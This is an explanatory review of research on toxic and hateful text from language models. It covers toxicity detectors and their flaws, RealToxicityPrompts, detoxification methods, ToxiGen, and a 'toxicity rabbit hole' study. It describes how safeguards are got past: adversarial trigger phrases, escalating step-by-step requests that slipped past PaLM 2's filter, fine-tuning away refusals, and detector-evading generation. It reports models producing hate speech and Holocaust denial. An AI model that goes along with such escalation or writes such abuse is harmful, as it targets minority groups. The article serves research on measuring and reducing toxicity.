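# Toxic and Hateful Text from Large Language Models: Studies, Misuse and Lessons for Social Platforms Run by AI

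## What counts as toxic text, how it is scored, and why models write it

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and they generate text in response to what a user types. Some of that text is abusive. A model may write slurs because someone worked hard to get it to, but it may also produce insults in response to an ordinary request. Abusive text also appears on a newer kind of social network, where the accounts are language models that answer one another's posts.

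How often models write abuse is hard to put in one number because how researchers define toxic text and which software they use to count it differ a good deal between studies.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful, harassing

"Toxic" is the broadest of the usual labels. The idea comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free tool, Perspective, became the standard way to measure toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The part about leaving is doubtful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there. Apparently, toxic posts can hold some readers' attention even if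 they drive others away.

Hate speech is a narrower category, covering text that attacks or demeans people for an identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender, disability or sexuality. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar working definition and notes that international human rights law has no universal one. The UN definition covers only speech that targets a person or group of people, so it excludes ridicule of a government, a religious leader or a doctrine. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

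Offensive text is impolite or profane, whether or not it has a target. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) distinguishes it from abusive text, which is usually also meant to hurt. Harassment has a target, but the target can be anyone. OpenAI's guide to its moderation tool, for example, classes hateful text about chess players as harassment, because they are not a protected group.

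Offensive language and hate speech do not always occur together, as two examples show. In the first, a user calls the immigrants on their street wonderful neighbours and puts a swear word before "wonderful". A strict reader might find that offensive, but it demeans nobody. In the second, a user writes courteously that people of a certain faith are generally less honest than everyone else. None of the words are rude, but the statement is hate speech under both definitions above. In the typology of *Understanding Abuse* (2017), it counts as implicit abuse, and as generalized abuse because it targets a group rather than a particular person. Implicit abuse is harder to judge because readers often need context to recognize it.

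Researchers use these words inconsistently. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, reviewed the labels in 18 datasets and found contradictions. One dataset uses "hate speech" only for threats and incitement to violence, and labels humiliation and discrimination "offensive language". Three others label all of these hate speech. Two teams could therefore apply their own definitions correctly to the same posts and report very different rates of hate speech.

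### How a detector turns text into a score

A detector is a classifier that labels text as toxic or hateful. To create the training data for several well-known detectors, up to ten human annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. Developers then trained a model to predict those ratings from the words alone. The model gives each new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

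The definition of toxicity enters this process only through the annotators. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that its annotators could mark a comment toxic for either reason alone.

A Perspective score reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than on an ordinary forum. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't reliably mean that eight in ten readers would object to the text, or that the text is very toxic.

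To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to pick a threshold and call everything above it toxic. Many studies use 0.7 for Perspective, often without giving a reason. Röttger and colleagues used 0.5. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tuned theirs to 0.4 in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a Microsoft study of web pages.

The choice of threshold matters. Suppose a network holds 1,000 posts, 50 of them toxic. With the threshold at 0.7, a detector flags 40 posts, 30 of them toxic. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic, here 30/40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the detector catches, here 30/50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so both must be high for F1 to be high. Suppose that with the threshold lowered to 0.5, the detector flags 90 posts,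 45 of them toxic.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Toxic among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

F1 is almost the same at both thresholds, yet a researcher who counted flags would report 4% toxic posts at one and 9% at the other, when the true rate is 5%. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the posts, close to the detector's rate of about 97% at 0.7.

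A detector's precision falls when toxic posts are rarer. On a calmer network with only 5 toxic posts in 1,000, the same detector at a threshold of 0.7 would catch 3 of them and still raise about 10 false alarms, so its precision would drop below a quarter.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, trained a classifier on 24,802 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90. For hate speech, which made up about 5% of the tweets, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61.

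Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,728 short test cases, including harmless ones that differ from hateful ones by only a few words, and in December 2020 ran them through Perspective's score for attacks on identity. Perspective got 89.5% of the hateful cases right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly passed 98% of the harmless profanity, but wrongly flagged nearly half of the positive statements about protected groups and most of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. So it might well have flagged the profane compliment to the neighbours because of the word "immigrants". *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) later tested five commercial detectors with five million queries and found that they too often relied on the names of groups. They also let through too much implicit hate, so the polite slander would have had a fair chance of getting past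 any of them.

### Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint

Research on language models often uses three detectors. One is Perspective, which launched in 2017, covers 18 languages and gives separate scores for toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and a few other categories. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted new requests for access only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. As of early December 2026, existing users can still score text, but from January nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement.

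Results from Jigsaw's toxicity model were never straightforward to reproduce. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a change log, so the same comment could score differently from one year to the next. The model's quality also varied by language. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and the same insult scored 0.97 in English.

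Detoxify is the open alternative to Perspective that researchers use most. Laura Hanu built it at Unitary, a company that works on harmful content, and anyone can download it, which lets a research team keep the exact version it used. Its scores are hardly independent of Perspective's, though, because its training data come from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. In *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the notes to one of Detoxify's models, Hanu warns that a comment with swearing in it will probably be scored as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Hanu adds that the copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from Detoxify's own library. Saying only that a study used Detoxify therefore doesn't fully describe its method.

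OpenAI's Moderation endpoint is a free service that checks text or images sent by a developer's program. It has 13 categories, including hate, harassment and a threatening form of each, and returns a score for every category along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and not as automatic verdicts. For example, a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. The company also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to reset their score thresholds later.

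OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists scores of 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment for the current model, from tests dating to its release in September 2024. The scores are the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. Jigsaw's competition data consist of comments that people posted online. Detectors may do better or worse on machine-written hate, and a benchmark called HateBench tests this.

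### Why models write it

A language model continues text. It breaks the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot replies in the same way, by continuing a transcript that contains the operator's standing instructions and the user's message.

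The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts real text well. That goal doesn't distinguish civil text from abuse. In real forums, insults often follow insults, so a model that predicts forum text well has to learn that pattern.

Language models can pick up toxic language from their training text, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a vast public copy of the web. *What's in the Box?* (2021) documented hate speech in Common Crawl even after filtering. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1–4.1% of pages in such web collections are toxic. Their definition of "toxic" is broader than usual and includes fraud guides and health disinformation, so the share that is abusive in the ordinary sense must be smaller. Even so, a small percentage of trillions of tokens amounts to a great many examples. The same team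 also gave models openings designed to test for harm, some of which looked innocuous, and 26.7% of the 10,376 continuations were harmful. Because the team chose the openings for this purpose, the result does not estimate the rate in everyday use.

Before training, developers can drop pages by web address, by a list of banned words or by a detector's score, the three methods described in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Heavy filtering also removes good text, and which text is lost depends on the detector's mistakes. Perspective flags African-American English and the reclaimed slurs of gay and transgender writers too readily, so filtering with it removes more of those communities' writing. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues add that researchers have often graded the finished models with Perspective too, and because it makes the same mistakes there, the grades cannot show what the filter removed.

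Developers follow a model's main training with safety training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind more likely, such as a refusal rather than a string of slurs. This makes abuse improbable in conversations like the ones in the safety training, but the model retains what it learned from the web, and the effect may be too weak in unfamiliar kinds of conversation. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, reports toxic output under some conditions even from models with extensive safety training, such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Those are older models, and their failure rates do not apply to current ones.

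The remaining safeguards are filters around the model. An operator can run a detector on the user's message, the model's answer, or both. OpenAI's service can return scores for both along with the answer, but the scores don't change what the model generates, so the developer has to check them before showing the answer to anyone. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its users can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing.

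### Routes to toxic output, and platforms run by models

Toxic output comes about in six main ways, and they can combine:

- Ordinary prompts: a harmless opening gets a toxic continuation that nobody asked for.
- Personas: a user or operator tells the model to play a character, and the character turns out abusive.
- Jailbreaks: a user writes a prompt meant to make the model ignore its safeguards.
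- Repeated requests: a user keeps asking, often for something slightly worse each time.
- Fine-tuning: someone trains a finished model further on chosen text, which can remove its safeguards or teach it abuse directly.
- Hostile text in what the model reads: insults in a conversation or a feed make further insults a likelier continuation.

Hostile input deserves particular attention on an LLM-run social platform, a social network such as Chirper.ai where language models operate all or most of the accounts. Each of these accounts is an agent, a language model that acts by itself over time, here by posting, replying and following. Its operator often gives it a persona in its standing instructions.

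Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which depends on whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, does not fit well on a platform where AI agents post. An agent insulted by another agent need not leave, and can keep posting for as long as its operator keeps it running. Toxic text might still drive away the people who read the discussion or set up the accounts.

An insult can change an agent's next post because the platform's software puts other agents' posts into the model's input. The model's reply then goes into the input of further agents, so a single hostile post can serve as a prompt many times. An agent's exposure means the toxic posts it has read before it writes. Researchers usually count only the ones it replied to. A reply proves that the post was in the input, but the agent may have read many others without replying.

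## RealToxicityPrompts: toxic continuations of ordinary sentences

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that a few meaningless words, which they called a universal trigger, could make a language model write racist text whatever the user typed next. They used an automated search, guided by the model's own parameters, to find a trigger for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that anyone could download. They read 100 outputs that the phrase produced from the smallest GPT-2, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The name of an ethnic group by itself produced only 2 in 100, so most of the effect came from the rest of the phrase. With the same phrase, 58% of outputs from a GPT-2 three times as large were explicitly racist, although the search had not used that model.

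Nobody types such a phrase by accident, so the result was weak evidence about ordinary use. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary use in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They gave models the beginnings of about 100,000 real sentences and scored the continuations for toxicity.

### Where the prompts came from

RealToxicityPrompts took its sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the team scored sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale between 0 and 1. They cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt (about 12 tokens on average) and scored the halves separately. That gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

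Half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only about a fifth of the prompts did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts are harmless openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. The non-toxic prompts therefore probably lead to abuse more often than the openings of random sentences from the web would.

The team tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text it should imitate. The two versions used the codes for web pages and Wikipedia, respectively. All five models only predicted text and had none of the safety training that chatbots now get. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

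### Twenty-five tries per prompt

Gehman and colleagues reported two numbers. The first, expected maximum toxicity, describes a model's worst output. Take the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, then average those highest scores over all N prompts. If s(p, i) is the score of continuation i of prompt p:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ s(p, i)

The second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If a test had only two prompts, and their most toxic continuations scored 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and the toxicity probability would be 0.5.

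| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

About half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, but a much smaller share of single outputs was toxic. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 independent tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. GPT-2's 48% would correspond to about 2.6% of single outputs if every prompt were equally risky. Some prompts are much riskier than others, so the true average must be higher. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured this average directly in a later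 replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They took one continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2, and 4.2% scored 0.5 or more.

A 2% rate of toxic output may go unnoticed in a single chat, but it adds up where a model posts all day. If 500 agents each post 20 times a day, a 2% rate means about 200 toxic posts daily. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about ten a day, and a single agent would have a 63% chance of writing at least one in its first 1,000 posts. Even for ordinary applications, *GLaM* (2021), which describes one of Google's large models, warned that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem.

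The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. Within 100 unprompted outputs, the expected highest toxicity score passed 0.5 for all five. The Wikipedia version of CTRL was noticeably less toxic than the others in this test, but lost most of that advantage when given prompts. So a prompt can affect toxicity as much as the kind of text a model is supposed to imitate. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one output scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while the innocuous ones tended to end in an open quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase.

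### Toxic pages in the training text

To find where the abuse came from, Gehman and colleagues scored the web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. OpenAI had left out pages from a list of offensive Reddit forums, yet 4.3% of the rest scored as toxic. In OpenWebText, the public imitation of that collection, the figure was 2.1%. The team also traced pages to the forums where people had shared them, and found at least 40,000 from a forum that Reddit had quarantined and 4,000 from a white-supremacist forum that Reddit had banned. The real numbers are probably higher, because OpenAI's collection has no web addresses and the team could trace only the pages that also appear in OpenWebText.

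An audit like this shows that the model saw toxic pages, but not how much they changed its output. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested this by training the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on differently filtered versions of C4, a large web collection. Without extra filtering, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. This fell to 28% when the team removed every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, and to 17% when they lowered the limit to 0.05. Toxic pages clearly affect the output, but the strictest filter did not eliminate toxic continuations even though it removed 78% of the collection.

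### Detoxification and what it costs

Gehman and colleagues also compared ways of making an already trained GPT-2 less toxic. Some methods trained the model further, and others changed only how the software picks each token. The table gives the probability of at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | How it works | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
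| Attribute conditioning | Further training on pages labelled toxic or non-toxic, then a request for the non-toxic kind | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Word filter | Bans a list of slurs and swear words | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | Favours tokens that are common in non-toxic text | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic pages only | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | 0.49 | 0.17 |

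The word filter barely helped, because a model can be abusive without using any of the banned words. The comparison is biased towards PPLM, which looks best, because the team sampled only ten continuations per prompt from it instead of 25, giving it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They sampled fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds per output, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. A 17% chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten tries could mean anything up to about 37% in 25, so it is unclear whether PPLM beats DAPT on non-toxic prompts.

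Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts, a method from 2021 that adds two helper models. One helper, the expert, has had further training on non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. For each possible next token, the software combines their probabilities with those of the base model:

P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α

The replication set the steering strength, α, to 1.5. If the anti-expert assigns a swear word ten times the probability that the expert does, the formula multiplies the word's weight by 0.1^1.5, or about 0.03. If both assign a token the same probability, its weight stays the same.

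With DExperts, the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 4.2% to zero. The team then used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of politely worded, machine-written hate speech, and 1.5% of the outputs scored as toxic, which they take as a sign that the method is weaker against implicit hate. That is plausible, since the anti-expert learned mainly from openly abusive comments. But they report no ToxiGen result for plain GPT-2, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. Perspective also tends to miss implicit hate, so the true rate may well be above 1.5%.

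DExperts raised generation time from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, and to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. The higher token limit in the ToxiGen test, 30 per output instead of 20, explains most of the last increase, though Surana and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the prompts.

These experiments all rely on a detector to identify toxic text. Welbl and colleagues tested that reliance by combining several methods, including a filter that generated up to four outputs and returned the first that a separate classifier rated non-toxic. Together with the strictest training filter, it cut the probability of toxicity for non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. People who rated samples from each version of the model agreed that detoxification had made the text less toxic overall. But after the strongest measures, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Much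 of the remaining measured toxicity was detector error. For example, 30.2% of the strictest filter's outputs with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Some other false alarms occurred because outputs were cut off after 20 tokens, which can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word.

Detoxification also made the model worse at handling text by and about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors roughly equally well, but after filtering, its loss rose more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing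 Minority Voices* (2021) tested several detoxification methods on similar tweets, and Welbl and colleagues report that its results for African-American English agree with theirs. A platform could end up with agents that seem polite mainly because they avoid talking about certain people.

### Scores that change after publication

RealToxicityPrompts became a standard test, and researchers later reused its prompts on ChatGPT while it played assigned characters. Many researchers compared their results with scores from earlier papers. Such comparisons work only if the toxicity detector stays the same, but the detector they used, Perspective, changed over time.

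Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although their text was unchanged. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring that quarter held about 5,000.

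The change was large enough to alter research results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They also rescored UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. UDDIA's developers had compared it with older methods using those methods' published scores, so part of its apparent lead arose because Perspective had become more lenient. When the team rescored all the methods, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others and DAPT looked better.

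They advised rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time, and treating old scores as outdated if the text itself is unavailable. Perspective's shutdown leaves researchers only a few weeks to rescore texts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future detectors against these fixed scores, but the archive won't include scores for text from new models.

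### More languages and newer models

RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is a successor with 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. Most of the prompts come from web pages, but the researchers found so little toxic text in nine of the languages that they added machine translations. The prompts are much longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts, at about 400 tokens each.

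The team tested 62 models on a sample of these prompts and reported each model's average toxicity, the mean detector score across all its continuations. An average of 0.08 therefore does not mean that 8% of outputs were toxic. The lowest average was 0.078, for the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the highest was 0.328, for Pythia-6.9B, which had no safety training. Models trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences scored clearly lower than plain text predictors. The choice of preference-training method made little difference.

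Toxicity scores were also somewhat higher in languages with less training text available. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 0.197 in the languages with the most training text and 0.216 in those with the least. Part of this gap may come from the detector, Perspective, whose quality also varies by language. Within the Pythia family, toxicity rose with model size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Across all the plain text predictors, though, size explained almost none of the variation in toxicity.

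*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) is another multilingual set, with about 1,000 prompts. Some are professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and others target insults specific to one culture. The team also asked ten language models to judge toxicity. The models' accuracy was acceptable, but they often disagreed with human judges about how toxic a prompt was as a whole, and they struggled with subtle harms such as microaggressions. These weaknesses matter because researchers now need a replacement for Perspective, and a language model is one of the obvious candidates.

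Refusal training seems to carry over between languages to some extent. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refusal training in different mixes of languages. On RTP-LX, English-only training worked best, and attacks succeeded an average of 1.56% of the time in high-resource languages and 0.99% in the others. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, training on several high-resource languages did better, with a success rate for attacks of 2.82% in those languages. By the earlier arithmetic, even a 1% rate gives about a 22% chance of at least one failure in 25 tries.

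*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, provides the most direct comparison of models with and without such training. The researchers gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to seven open-weight models. They tested two of the models in both a plain version and an "Instruct" version, which was further trained to follow instructions.

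| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

These percentages can't be compared with those from 2020. The Delft team define toxicity probability as an average score, yet for plain Llama on toxic prompts they report a probability of 98.75% and a maximum of only 0.84. An average can't be higher than the maximum, so the figure is more likely some count of toxic outputs. Comparing the two versions in each pair is still useful if the team scored both the same way. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current flagship models may behave quite differently.

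In both pairs, instruction training removed most of the toxic output after non-toxic prompts but much less of it after toxic ones. Jain and colleagues also found that the toxicity of a prompt and of its continuation correlated at 0.65 in plain models and still at 0.44 in instruction-trained ones. Once a thread on an LLM-run platform has turned abusive, an agent may therefore behave more as models did after toxic prompts, even if the same model does well with harmless ones.

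## ToxiGen and the "toxicity rabbit hole": hate speech written by models as research data

Detectors learn from examples, and in 2022 researchers had few examples of politely worded hate speech. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to supply more by having GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be hateful and half meant to be harmless. Surana and colleagues later used this collection to test DExperts.

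### Why the team wanted hate without slurs

Researchers had mostly gathered hate speech by searching social media for keywords. Posts found that way tend to contain slurs and swear words, so a detector trained on them has few examples of subtler abuse to learn from. Such collections also contain few harmless posts about minorities. In one, Social Bias Frames, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. A detector can do well on such data by treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity, which may explain many of the false alarms that Röttger and colleagues found in Perspective.

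With GPT-3, the team could choose the groups and balance the two kinds of statement, with roughly 10,000 of each per group. They counted a statement as implicit if it contained no word from a list of profanities. By this measure, 98.2% of ToxiGen is implicit, compared with 30.2% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled. The measure is loose, since an open call for violence would count as implicit if it contained no listed profanity.

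*(De)ToxiGen*, Microsoft's own account of the project, gives a reason for not paying people to write the statements: writing hate speech can harm their mental health.

### How GPT-3 wrote the statements

GPT-3 tends to continue a list of similar sentences with another of the same kind. The team collected hateful examples from hate forums and Reddit, and harmless ones from blogs and news articles. They showed GPT-3 some of these, picked the best of its outputs and added them to the examples. This gave them 26 sets of examples, one hateful and one harmless for each group. GPT-3 produced 260,012 statements from these sets.

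The other 14,174 came from a method called ALICE, which uses a detector to steer GPT-3 as it writes. The detector was HateBERT, an open model trained on abusive text. ALICE favours plausible continuations that the detector is likely to misclassify. After hateful examples it favours text that the detector rates as harmless, and after harmless examples it does the reverse. In a test with 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of ALICE's statements, compared with 16.8% of GPT-3's ordinary ones.

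### What human judges thought of them

Nobody read most of the statements before release. The team labeled each one hateful or harmless based on the examples given to GPT-3, so the label reflects what the team wanted and may not match what the model wrote.

To check the data, three people rated each of 792 statements for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. They found 30.2% harmful and 4% ambiguous. Hartvigsen and colleagues also report that, of the statements the raters found toxic, 94.5% were hate speech. This figure doesn't measure how many of the statements labelled hateful in the data were hateful.

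The test with 125 prompts gives a better idea of that. The judges found 42 of the 62 ordinary statements that GPT-3 wrote after hateful examples toxic, or 67.7%. If that rate held throughout, about a third of the statements labelled hateful would have the wrong label, although with so few prompts the true share could be from a fifth to more than two-fifths. With ALICE, the judges found only 40.3% of the statements written after hateful examples toxic, and the average harm rating was also lower, at 2.97 against 3.75. So ALICE got past HateBERT partly by making the text milder, and in those cases the detector wasn't really wrong.

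For 90.5% of the statements, most of the judges thought a person had written them. But every statement in the test came from GPT-3, with no human-written ones for comparison, so judges who usually guess "human" would give the same result. The judges rated the statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a human author or a machine.

### Better detectors, mostly for GPT-3's text

The team then trained two existing detectors further on ToxiGen and tested them on three collections of human-written text. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

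| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both detectors improved on every test set despite the noisy labels. They still weren't good on human-written text, and the RoBERTa detector barely beat guessing on DynaHate. The much larger gains on ToxiGen's own test set suggest they learned a good deal about how GPT-3 in particular writes.

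On an LLM-run platform that would be less of a drawback, because models write the posts there too. They would be newer models, though, and a detector that has learned the patterns in GPT-3's text may not recognise theirs. HateBench's dataset allows a fairer test because it has labelled text from several models. Detectors may also need updating as models get better at disguising toxicity. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for producing implicit toxicity that existing detectors miss. The model's outputs can then be used to train better detectors.

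### The toxicity rabbit hole

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023) studies how extreme a model's text becomes when someone keeps asking it to go further, whereas ToxiGen focused on subtle text. The team, at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), presented the work at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024.

Each run began with a bland sentence calling the members of some group nice or not nice. The researchers asked the model for a more toxic version, then repeatedly asked it to make its latest answer more toxic. A run ended when the model's safety filter blocked the exchange or the model repeated an earlier answer. The researchers hoped small steps would lead the model to write things it would have refused to write if asked directly.

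They started with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Its filter rated each exchange for several kinds of harm, and users could choose how strict it was. The team chose the loosest setting, which blocked only what the filter rated highly likely to be harmful, so the results don't cover stricter settings.

The experiment had 75,960 runs, one for each combination of identity group (1,266), opening sentence (two) and set of randomness settings (30). In 70,477 runs, or 93%, PaLM 2 wrote at least one version that was more toxic. The average run produced 5.1 such versions.

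| Kind of group | Groups | First requests blocked | Average steps before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 50 | 23.8% | 3.53 |
| Nationalities | 193 | 10.75% | 5.01 |
| Ethnic groups | 1,023 | 5.41% | 5.21 |

The filter blocked first requests most often when they were about religious groups. For ethnic groups, it blocked 5.41% of first requests. At that rate, those runs would have lasted about 17 steps on average, (1 − 0.0541) / 0.0541. They lasted about five, so either the filter blocked more requests as the toxicity rose or the model soon started repeating itself.

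A run ended when the filter rated a text highly unsafe, so only the last text in a run could have that rating. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless describe this pattern as a catastrophic safety failure. The texts that the filter let through are better evidence of a failure. The team sampled 300 of PaLM 2's texts that contained words for killing, and 80.3% had no disclaimer or criticism.

### Which groups the models attacked

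Women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people were among PaLM 2's most frequent targets, although none of the opening sentences mentioned them. Jews, Muslims and Black people were also common targets. The model's texts used old stereotypes and dehumanising comparisons, and often called for a group to lose its rights, leave the country or die. Across the models in the study, 10,484 texts mentioned the Holocaust, and 94.9% misrepresented it, for example by denying it or blaming its victims. Another language model made that count, and a manual check of 200 texts supported it.

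The instructions allowed the model to add new groups but didn't say which ones, so its choice of groups is more informative about what it had learned than the fact that it added any. When the researchers left out the permission, PaLM 2 still added groups, but fewer. They also reworded the request ten ways and tried other opening sentences, with similar results, but they describe these checks through examples and give no rates.

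The same procedure worked on nine other models, including Mistral 7B, Vicuna and Alpaca, all small enough for a research team to run itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted it. The models that failed produced similar content and often repeated some of the same words for violence. Mixing several models on a platform may therefore not spread the abuse more evenly, because they may all target the same groups.

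The toxicity rabbit hole shows a weakness of filters that judge each exchange alone. If each version is only slightly worse than the one before, the filter may not react until the text is already extreme. An operator who can see the whole thread could watch for the trend instead. The rabbit hole doesn't show that threads between agents escalate by themselves, because a person asked for more toxicity at every step.

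The researchers told Google what they had found. They write that Google has since strengthened its safeguards, and RIT reported that the company had fixed the issues from the initial study. Neither statement includes results from a retest.

### Later tests and a second look at the data

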